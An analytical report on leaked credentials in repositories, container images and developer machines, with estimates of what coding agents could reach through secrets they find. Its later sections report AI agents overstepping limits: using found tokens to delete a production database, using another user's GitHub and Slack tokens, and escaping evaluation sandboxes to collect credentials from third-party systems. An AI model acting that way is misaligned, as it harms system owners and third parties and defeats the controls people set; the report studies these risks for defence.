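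The results are compatible with GitGuardian's. In both datasets, Claude Code had a higher rate than people and made larger changes, and Kraishan's data end just as GitGuardian's curve was peaking. But many of the commits in GitGuardian's data are in personal projects where nobody else checks the code, whereas maintainers of popular projects usually review pull requests before accepting them. Kraishan's figures for Codex and Cursor also show that a rate measured for Claude Code in 2025 can't be generalized to all AI-assisted code.

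## How long leaked secrets work and what they permit

The studies measure different things, even where their percentages look similar. Some count repositories, others count web pages, and only some tested whether the secrets worked.

| Study and what it scanned | Data from | Unit | Share with a secret | Tested? | Share of secrets live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meli and colleagues: GitHub repositories with an open licence | April 2018 | repository | 1.5% | no | unknown |
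| Feng and colleagues: GitHub search results for password-related terms | summer 2021 | repository | 11.9% | no | unknown |
| GitGuardian: public GitHub | 2025 | repository | 5.6% | some types | not published (17% in 2023) |
| GitGuardian: internal repositories | 2025 | repository | 32.2% | some types | not published |
| GitGuardian: exposed GitLab servers | 2025 | repository | 12% | where possible | 12% |
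| GitGuardian: exposed Docker registries | 2025 | image | 18% | where possible | 15% |
| GitGuardian: Docker Hub | late 2024 | image | about 21% | where possible | 8.6% |
| Dahlmanns and colleagues: Docker Hub and open registries | 2022 | image | 8.5% | private keys only, by comparison with servers | 1.4% of private keys in use |
| Aqua Security: Travis CI logs | 2013–2022 | log | about 2 credentials per 100 logs | by some providers | at least half of those that some providers checked |
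| GitGuardian: machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2 | November 2025 | machine | at least 44% | where possible | at least 11% |
| Demir and colleagues: home pages | September 2025 | domain | 0.06% (live only) | yes | 21% of candidates, without GitHub and Cloudflare |
| Leon: Common Crawl | December 2024 | web page | 0.1% (live only) | yes | not published |
| GitGuardian: MCP files on public GitHub | 2025 | unique secret | not published | where possible | 8.8% |
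| Chen and colleagues: agent skills | February 2026 | skill | 0.6% (hardcoded) | no | unknown |

The safest comparisons are between figures from the same scanner with the same unit, such as GitGuardian's three repository rates. The 12% for exposed GitLab servers is much closer to the rate for public GitHub than to the 32.2% for internal repositories. The servers' owners weren't necessarily GitGuardian customers, so this is some evidence that 32.2% is high for company code in general. However, the scan could read only public projects on those servers, and companies may have kept their more sensitive ones private.

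The increase from 1.5% in 2018 to 5.6% in 2025 isn't a trend, because Meli and colleagues searched for 19 kinds of secret with a fixed format, while GitGuardian searches for hundreds of kinds and also for passwords. The website figures are low partly because they include only live secrets.

The share of secrets that were live is almost the same for MCP files (8.8%) and Docker Hub (8.6%), but the two are hard to compare because GitGuardian tested the MCP secrets when it found them, whereas some of the Docker images had been public for years. Secrets that GitGuardian couldn't test are counted as not live in both percentages, so the true shares are probably higher.

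### How long secrets keep working

In the longest follow-up, GitGuardian retested secrets from public GitHub that it had confirmed as live in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026, after three to four years in public.

These results exclude secrets that failed the first test or could not be tested. In its summary, GitGuardian drops this condition and says that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid. In 2023, about 17% of unique secrets were valid when the company found them. If the share was similar in 2022, about 11% of all secrets leaked that year were confirmed as still valid. An unknown number of those that nobody could test may be valid too.

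Secrets that leaked more recently may also stop working sooner. GitHub now reports more leaked secrets to the companies that issued them, and GitGuardian says this leads to quick revocation for partners such as OpenAI. The overall percentage could also combine very different rates for different types of secret. Some of the keys that still work may belong to abandoned projects with little left to protect.

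Owners who revoke a secret seem to do so early. The 2025 edition repeats an older finding that about 10% of exposed secrets stopped working within five days. But fewer than 9% of the 2022 secrets that were still live in January 2025 stopped working over the following year. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for half of them to stop working.

The yearly data breach report from the telecommunications company Verizon gives a much shorter time. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) quotes its median of 94 days to remediate secrets found in GitHub repositories. GitGuardian calls this "very much in line" with its own research, but the results conflict if they measure the same thing. With a median of 94 days, half the secrets would be fixed within about three months, but GitGuardian found that nearly two thirds of its 2022 secrets still worked after at least three years.

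Verizon probably counted only leaks that someone had fixed, which would make its median too short. Its chart shows the days to remediation for 141 leaks, and a leak has no such number until its owner deals with it. Verizon's data may also come from organisations that respond faster than the average GitHub user. The 2026 edition doesn't seem to update the figure, since the remediation time in Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) is for patching software flaws.

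### Why owners don't revoke them

Krause and colleagues surveyed 109 developers in 2021, and 59 of them (54%) mentioned renewing or revoking the secret as a response to a leak. Only 33 respondents had experienced a leak themselves, so many of the 59 were describing what they would do or what others had done. In 2022, the researchers interviewed 14 developers who had all experienced a leak. Ten had revoked or replaced the secret, and three had done neither.

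Interviewees repeatedly misunderstood how Git works. A developer who doesn't know that old commits stay readable will naturally think that deleting the line containing the secret solves the problem. Five interviewees found fixing a leak cumbersome, and three had trouble judging what damage it could do. One survey respondent described a team leader who had dismissed the whole team after a leak. Krause and colleagues suspect that such reactions discourage people from reporting later leaks.

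Replacing a secret can also break the programs that use it. GitGuardian says copies often exist in other repositories, build systems and container images. In the example company from the first section, the database password was in four files across two repositories. Deleting it from one file would take a minute, but changing the password could cut both programs off from the database until all four files were updated.

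Warnings don't always reach the right person either. Three interviewees didn't discover their leak until weeks after GitHub had notified them. In a recent case, a contractor for the US cybersecurity agency CISA put dozens of internal credentials in a public GitHub repository. The credentials included keys for AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government use, and stayed public for almost six months, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026). A GitGuardian researcher contacted the site's journalist because the repository's owner wasn't responding (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

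A long lifetime matters more if strangers find leaked keys quickly. Researchers can measure how quickly this happens with decoy keys, which give no access but record every attempt to use them. GitGuardian, which offers such decoys, states that misuse begins within hours of exposure. This is plausible, since a new commit can appear in GitHub's search within seconds, but GitGuardian doesn't name a test that showed it.

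### What leaked tokens permit

Far fewer studies have measured what a leaked secret permits than whether it works. GitGuardian examined the permissions of leaked tokens for two code-hosting services in its 2025 edition:

| Permission | GitHub tokens | GitLab tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 95% (to repositories) | 58% |
| Read-only access | not published | 41% |
| Any write access | 96% | not published |

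GitGuardian describes all of these permissions as excessive, including the read-only ones. Whether they are excessive depends on the job, because a backup program needs to read everything. But read access to a company's code is enough to find more secrets in it.

The company doesn't say how many tokens it examined or how it chose them. They were almost certainly all live, because a service normally reveals a token's permissions only if it accepts the token.

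GitGuardian attributes the broad permissions to developers under time pressure, who grant everything to get a program working and then forget to restrict it. GitHub's older tokens also don't let a developer give a program access to one private repository without including all the others that the account can reach. Newer "fine-grained" tokens can be limited to chosen repositories, but only 104 of the 1,071 live GitHub tokens from Shai-Hulud 2 were of this type.

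Broad permissions don't always give access to much. A token with full access to an account that contains only one school exercise is nearly worthless, and some of the working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found on websites gave access to no repositories. Estimating what an agent could reach requires knowing both the permissions and what the account contains.

There is even less evidence about what leaked cloud keys permit. GitGuardian found more than 7,000 live AWS keys on Docker Hub but doesn't report what they allowed. To find out, a researcher would have to make requests in a stranger's account beyond the usual test request. Among the known examples, the most limited key could only add data to one stream, and the most powerful, from Unit 42's extortion case, let the attackers give themselves unlimited access.

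### Private keys and web certificates

Public records sometimes show who owns a leaked private key and what it is used for, which can't be learned from the key alone. A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a particular public key belongs to the site. Public logs record these certificates, so researchers can search the logs for the public keys that match leaked private keys.

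In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues from GitGuardian and Google (2026) examined 945,560 unique private keys that had leaked on GitHub and Docker Hub since 2021. They matched 42,690 of them (4.5%) to certificates. Some of the remaining keys are for remote login or private networks and could still do harm, while others come from tests and documentation.

On 12 September 2025, 2,622 of the keys (0.3%) still had a valid certificate. As with the server keys in container images, someone who can intercept a visitor's connection can use such a key to impersonate the website, but not to log in to it. About 45% of these certificates were wildcards, which each cover many subdomains.

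Owners rarely revoked these certificates. The team found only 80 revoked certificates, three of them with a compromised key as the stated reason. About 22% of the certificates that passed the team's offline checks differed from the one the website was using. The owners of these sites may have installed a new key without revoking the old certificate, so someone with the leaked key could still impersonate the site. The team also writes that 20% of the valid certificates had been exposed for over two years, but it measured exposure up to each certificate's expiry date, so some of that time was still in the future.

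Ferry and colleagues sent more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 recipients and received 54 answers. They give this as 9% of those contacted, which fits the 600 organisations they had identified, but 54 out of 1,706 is only 3%. They then asked nine certificate authorities to revoke 2,193 certificates directly. GitGuardian writes that all the keys and certificates "were finally revoked", but the paper's results for January 2026 contradict this:

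| Status of the 2,622 certificates | Number |
|---|---|
| Expired | 1,534 |
| Revoked | 484 |
| Apparently still valid | at least 162 |
| Unclear | up to 442 |

Most of the certificates expired. This is an advantage over API keys, many of which work until someone revokes them, and it will grow as the maximum lifetime of a new certificate falls to 47 days by March 2029. But if the owner renews the certificate with the same key, the leaked key works again. One leaked key had 4,614 certificates over three years.

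### When a secret's scope grows

A secret can also gain permissions after it leaks, as happened with Google keys in web pages that could later use Gemini. These keys were originally meant to identify a project, for example so that Google could charge it for showing a map. But as Leon explains, a new key worked by default with every Google service enabled in its project, including any a developer added later, and Google didn't warn the owner.

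One of these keys was on a Google product's website and had been public since at least February 2023, before Gemini was available to outside programs. Leon reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Google reclassified the problem as a bug on 2 December, after Truffle Security showed it examples from Google's own websites.

Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites several victims' reports of large bills. One developer wrote on Reddit that a stolen Gemini key had run up $82,000 in charges within 48 hours, and a small business in Canada reported $10,000. These are the victims' own accounts, so they show that such charges can happen but not how often they do.

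Google (2026) announced that Gemini had stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026. Older keys with explicit restrictions continued to work. According to Google's documentation, new keys from its AI Studio website are a different type, which works only with Gemini by default. Truffle Security reports that Google planned to reject all the older keys by September.

A scanner that tested one of these Google keys in 2022 and again in early 2026 could have found that it worked both times, even though the key gave access to much more the second time. GitGuardian's retest likewise shows how many secrets still worked, but not whether their scope had changed.

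### The dispute over untested secrets

In both articles about the Google keys, Truffle Security recommends scanning with a setting that reports only verified secrets. This keeps false alarms low but leaves out every secret the scanner can't test. GitGuardian argues that companies would miss 46% of critical secrets if they dealt only with those confirmed as live. It also estimates that about 10% of live secrets have little impact, for instance because they belong to a test environment.

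The first part of the argument is sound in principle. GitGuardian has seen keys for more than 1,270 providers, and each provider's keys need their own test. Many passwords, such as those for databases inside a company's network, can't be tested from outside.

The 46% is less certain. It comes from unresolved leaks at GitGuardian's business customers, and "critical" means that GitGuardian gave the secret a risk score of at least 85 out of 100. GitGuardian doesn't report that anyone checked what these secrets gave access to.

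GitGuardian's score may also rank secrets higher if they passed a test. The company counts 17,000 critical secrets that it can't test. If these are 46% of all critical secrets, about 20,000 others can be tested. GitGuardian rates another 80,000 untestable secrets as high risk, and says that a live-only approach would miss 83% of secrets in the two categories combined. That also leaves about 20,000 testable secrets, so almost every testable secret in the two categories is critical. This could be because passing the test adds enough points to move a secret into the top category. In that case, the 46% depends partly on how the company designed its score.

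In the same data, GitGuardian's customers had 1.3 million secrets that couldn't be tested, and only one in 76 of these was critical. Many of the others may not be secrets at all, since generic detectors are prone to false alarms, so counting everything could overstate the problem. One developer interviewed by Krause and colleagues complained that a scanner mostly flagged strings that were supposed to be in the code.

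The study of private keys shows a drawback to each way of counting leaks. Counting only keys confirmed to work would probably have missed the 2,622 with valid certificates, because a scanner can't test a private key without knowing where it is used. But counting every leaked key would have included more than 300 others for each one with a valid certificate.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. GitGuardian sells the risk scoring it recommends, and Truffle Security sells a scanner known for verification. GitGuardian also relies on live tests when it counts secrets from its less precise detectors.

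For an estimate of what an agent could reach, the number of secrets tested and found live is a lower limit on how many of the found secrets work. Adding all the untested ones without first estimating how many are real and still work would give far too high a figure.

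## Estimating what an agent could reach with secrets it finds

A secret in a repository gives an agent access only if several conditions hold. For an agent fixing a checkout page to reach customer records, the database password must be in a file the agent can open, and the agent must open that file. The password must still work and give access to those records. The agent's machine must also be able to connect to the database over the network, and the agent must use the password.

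| Condition | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| A secret is in something the agent can read | Shares of repositories, images, web pages and machines |
| The agent reads it | No rate for ordinary work |
| The secret is live | Shares of found secrets, with many types untestable |
| Its scope matters | Permissions of some GitHub and GitLab tokens |
| The network lets the agent use it | Nothing direct |
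| The agent uses it | Individual incidents |

The chance that all six conditions hold is the product of their chances, provided that each is estimated assuming the conditions above it hold, because the conditions affect each other. An agent that can't log in to a service has a reason to look for a password, so it is more likely both to read one and to use it. Whether a secret is live and whether the agent can use it are also linked, because a secret may work from the agent's network but not from the scanner's, or the other way round.

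### Ten repositories

Suppose a company gives an agent access to n repositories. Let p be the share of repositories with a secret and v the chance that such a secret is live. If each affected repository contains exactly one secret, the chance that a given repository contains a live one is pv. If the repositories are also independent of each other, the chance that none of them does is (1 − pv)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one live secret is:

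1 − (1 − pv)ⁿ

GitGuardian's figure for internal repositories gives p = 0.322. To count any secret, live or not, set v to 1. For ten repositories, the result is:

1 − 0.678¹⁰ = about 98%

For live secrets, the 12% from exposed GitLab servers gives pv = 0.322 × 0.12 = 0.0386, and:

1 − 0.9614¹⁰ = about 33%

On these assumptions, the agent's files almost certainly contain at least one secret, and there is about a one in three chance that they contain one that still works.

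However, repositories in the same company aren't independent. In the example company, "shop" and "admin" contain the same database password. At the extreme, all ten repositories contain the same secret or none does. The chance of a live secret is then pv, or about 4%, and the chance of any secret drops from 98% to 32%. In an intermediate case, secrets would appear in repositories at random, but every affected repository would contain the same password. The chance of a live secret would then be 98% × 12%, or about 12%.

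GitGuardian gives some evidence that copying is common. Among customers of its product for managing machine credentials, duplicated secrets made up 15.6% of the policy violations it flagged. This figure doesn't measure how many repositories share a typical secret, so the right value between 4% and 33% is unknown. In every case, an average of 0.39 out of ten repositories have a live secret. With more correlation, the affected repositories are concentrated in fewer companies, and each of those companies has more of them.

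The two inputs also come from different populations, probably GitGuardian's customers for p and exposed company servers for v. The customers' own live share could be higher or lower, so it is worth trying other values:

| Live share (v) | Where it comes from | Ten independent repositories | Ten fully correlated repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | MCP files on public GitHub | 25% | 3% |
| 12% | Exposed GitLab servers | 33% | 4% |
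| 15% | Exposed Docker registries | 39% | 5% |
| 34% | The same GitLab servers, assuming that only specific secrets could be tested | 69% | 11% |

The last row is probably too high for all secrets together, because many generic findings are false alarms.

Assuming one secret per affected repository makes the estimate too low. On the exposed GitLab servers, GitGuardian found 57,000 secrets in 7,871 repositories, or about seven in each. If every affected internal repository held seven secrets, each with an independent 12% chance of being live, ten internal repositories would have about an 88% chance of containing at least one live secret. That figure is too high, because secrets in the same repository tend to stop working together. For example, when a company shuts down an old project, all of its keys may stop working at once.

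Using the GitLab servers for both inputs avoids mixing populations. The 7,871 repositories were 12% of those scanned, so the scan covered about 66,000 repositories and found about 6,800 live secrets. If each live secret were in a different repository, 10.4% of the repositories would contain one, which is the highest share possible. The chance that at least one of ten independent repositories contains a live secret is therefore at most about 67%. The formula gives only 14% if each affected repository has one secret. The true value depends on how the live secrets were spread across repositories, which GitGuardian doesn't report.

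These estimates all assume that the agent reads the secret. If, hypothetically, an agent opened the relevant file in only one in ten affected repositories, the 33% would fall to about 4%. The 32.2% may also include secrets that remain only in old commits. Scope makes less difference if GitGuardian is right that about 10% of live secrets have little impact, since leaving those out lowers the 33% only to 30%.

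### A developer's machine

The 6,943 machines in GitGuardian's Shai-Hulud 2 data held 3,760 live secrets, or 0.54 per machine. If those secrets had been scattered over the machines at random, the number on each would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events. The share of machines with at least one would be:

1 − e^(−0.54) = about 42%

But a developer who works with many services has many keys, and another may have none. The share of machines with a live secret equals the average number of live secrets across all machines (0.54) divided by the average across affected machines. The Poisson formula implies that affected machines hold only 1.3 each on average. If they held two each, the share would be 27%, and if they held five, it would be 11%.

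GitGuardian doesn't publish how the live secrets were spread across machines, but its chart of all secrets suggests that a minority of machines held most of the secrets. If the chart counts every copy, the 17% of machines with more than 50 secrets held at least 65% of the total. If the live secrets were split between the two groups in the same proportions and distributed randomly within each, those machines would average about 2.1 live secrets and the others 0.23, so about 32% of all machines would have at least one. More clustering within the groups would lower that share further.

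The total counts each live token only once, even if several machines held it, so the true average per machine is probably higher than 0.54, and the 42% isn't a firm upper limit. The percentages also mostly describe CI runners, not laptops.

### Agents that used secrets they found

The best-documented case from ordinary work is the deletion of PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using, on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and vehicles. Its founder described the incident the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a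 storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

The agent searched for a key it could use for the deletion and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. A single request from the agent deleted the production database in nine seconds.

Railway had reasons to dispute this account but confirms its main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) adds that the token covered the whole account. Press coverage such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* relies on Crane for the token's details, so it isn't separate evidence.

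Early accounts overstate the lasting damage. When Crane wrote his post, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate copies for disasters.

Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model asked about its mistake writes a plausible account from the record of the conversation. The record of the request and the token is much stronger evidence.

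Two months earlier, Anthropic, the model's developer, had reported similar behaviour in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic staff had asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but it wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found another user's GitHub token and used that. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to someone else.

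In another case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. Anthropic had deliberately given it broad access to the computer it was running on, where it found a Slack token. It used the token with curl, a common program for sending web requests, to send its question to a Slack bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message appeared in a public channel under the user's name.

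Anthropic also had another model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work. The check found "occasional" incidents of the kinds staff had reported, including aggressive acquisition of login tokens. Readers can't calculate a rate because Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of actions.

Its controlled tests don't supply the missing rate either. In one, the model operated programs through their windows and menus. Anthropic made the tasks impossible and added an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as a credential that would get past a login page. Opus 4.6 took such shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor. The result combines credentials with other shortcuts, and Anthropic designed the tasks to elicit shortcuts, so the test can't show how often the model uses such credentials in normal work.

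In a separate set of more than a hundred coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more cautious than its predecessor about risky actions, including deleting data volumes. But the PocketOS agent, which ran on the same model, deleted a data volume. A model can be more careful on average and still make a serious mistake in one of the many tasks people give it.

### Found passwords in hacking tests

Agents have also used found credentials on real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, in which developers test how well a model can break into computers. OpenAI reports that, starting on 8 July 2026, agents in its evaluations reached the public internet by exploiting a flaw in the service that gave them controlled access to software packages. They found exposed credentials there belonging to users of Hugging Face and other services, and used some of those credentials to gain access. Of all the incidents,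 this one is most directly connected to the public leaks that scanners count.

Anthropic's evaluations went wrong in a similar way. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a security company that automatically installed Python packages to check them for malware. Code from Claude ran at the company, took credentials and gained access to other systems.

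SecurityWeek reports an earlier incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but couldn't because of a flaw in the setup. It then reached a third party's system, which it treated as part of the exercise, and found a password that gave it administrator access. It used this access to collect more credentials, change account settings and read one person's private data. It stopped only when its computing budget ran out.

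Anthropic explains that such evaluations simulate real attacks, so the models were looking for ways in because that was their task. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about an agent asked to build a checkout page. They are better evidence of what one password can lead to, because in both of Anthropic's cases the first break-in gave the agent more credentials.

These cases show that agents sometimes use secrets nobody gave them, but not how often. People report an incident when something breaks or when a monitor flags it. An agent that reads a password and ignores it leaves nothing to report, and one that uses a password to finish its task may go unnoticed. A useful study would record how often agents find a working secret during ordinary tasks, and in how many of those tasks they use it.

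Even a low rate of misuse could matter for a company that uses agents heavily. If agents misused a found secret in one task out of 10,000, a company that ran 500 tasks a day would have an incident about every 20 days. Both numbers are invented. A few hundred tasks without an incident wouldn't rule out a rate that low.

### What a list of tools leaves out

A list of an agent's tools leaves out what the agent could reach with secrets it finds. The checkout agent's list might be "read and edit files, run commands", which correctly describes what the developer set up. But the agent can open the customer database with the password in the .env file. If it reads old commits, it can also use the payment key that the developer deleted but never revoked.

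Anthropic's Slack case shows the problem most clearly. The model had no tool for searching the knowledge base, so a list of its tools would have suggested that it couldn't search there. But it could, using a token and a general program for web requests.

A fuller description would start with the files and environment variables that the agent can read. It would then add the systems that any live secrets there can open, the secrets stored in those systems, and so on until nothing new turned up. GitGuardian compares secrets nested this way to "Russian dolls". Nobody can complete such an inventory, because scanners miss secrets and can't test many of those they find. But a company can at least list the folders, variables and network addresses the agent can reach, and the tools it has.

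A list of an agent's tools gives a more accurate estimate of its reach if none of the tools can send arbitrary requests. An agent that can only read files may see a database password but can't log in with it, although it could copy the password into its answer or a log. Once an agent can run commands, its reach depends on the network and on the secrets it finds.

Railway's MCP server, which Abdelwahab recommends, offers agents a fixed set of tools and can limit what they do through the server. But an agent that can also run commands could still find a token elsewhere on the machine and send its request directly. Abdelwahab himself writes that the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safeguards this way, so his claim that the MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

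### How to break the chain

A secret is useful to an agent only if every condition holds, so a company can stop that use by reliably preventing any one of them. In the estimate for independent repositories, giving the agent access to one repository instead of ten lowers the chance of a live secret from 33% to about 4%. Making nine out of ten live secrets expire has almost the same effect.

Isolation means running the agent in a container or on a separate machine, with only the files it needs and connections only to approved addresses. This keeps most secrets out of reach and makes others useless because the agent can't connect to the services they unlock. But the agent needs the project folder, which may contain the .env file, and it often needs to download software packages. OpenAI's agents got out through the package service. Isolation lowers the risk only while the barrier works, and the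 incidents in the evaluations began with barriers that failed.

Short-lived credentials are less likely to still work when an agent finds them. GitGuardian recommends replacing fixed keys with a system that gives each program short-term access after it proves its identity. Many companies are far from doing this. Among GitGuardian's customers, 60.4% of the policy violations it flagged were secrets that had outlived their intended lifetime. Short lifetimes don't help against an agent that runs inside a build job while the job's token is valid. An agent that can act under the program's identity may also be able to request a new token.

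An agent can do less with a secret it finds if the secret's scope is narrow. In the PocketOS case, the two sides disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by action, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit them to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the process didn't make this choice obvious.

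Even the narrower token might have been able to delete the database volume. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's limits on ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. He mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, which is meant for outside applications. A token for managing the production system's web addresses would probably have needed access to production. To rule out the deletion, Crane would have needed a token that could only change web addresses.

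Instructions are a weaker safeguard. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent still deleted the volume. Anthropic found that changing the instructions reduced some of the model's excessive initiative in coding, and it updated Claude Code accordingly. Changing the instructions didn't help when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its interface so that customers can undo a volume deletion within 48 hours, whether a person or a program requested it. An agent with a found token could still delete a volume, but the owner could restore it in that time. If an agent used a password to read customer records, however, nobody could undo the disclosure.
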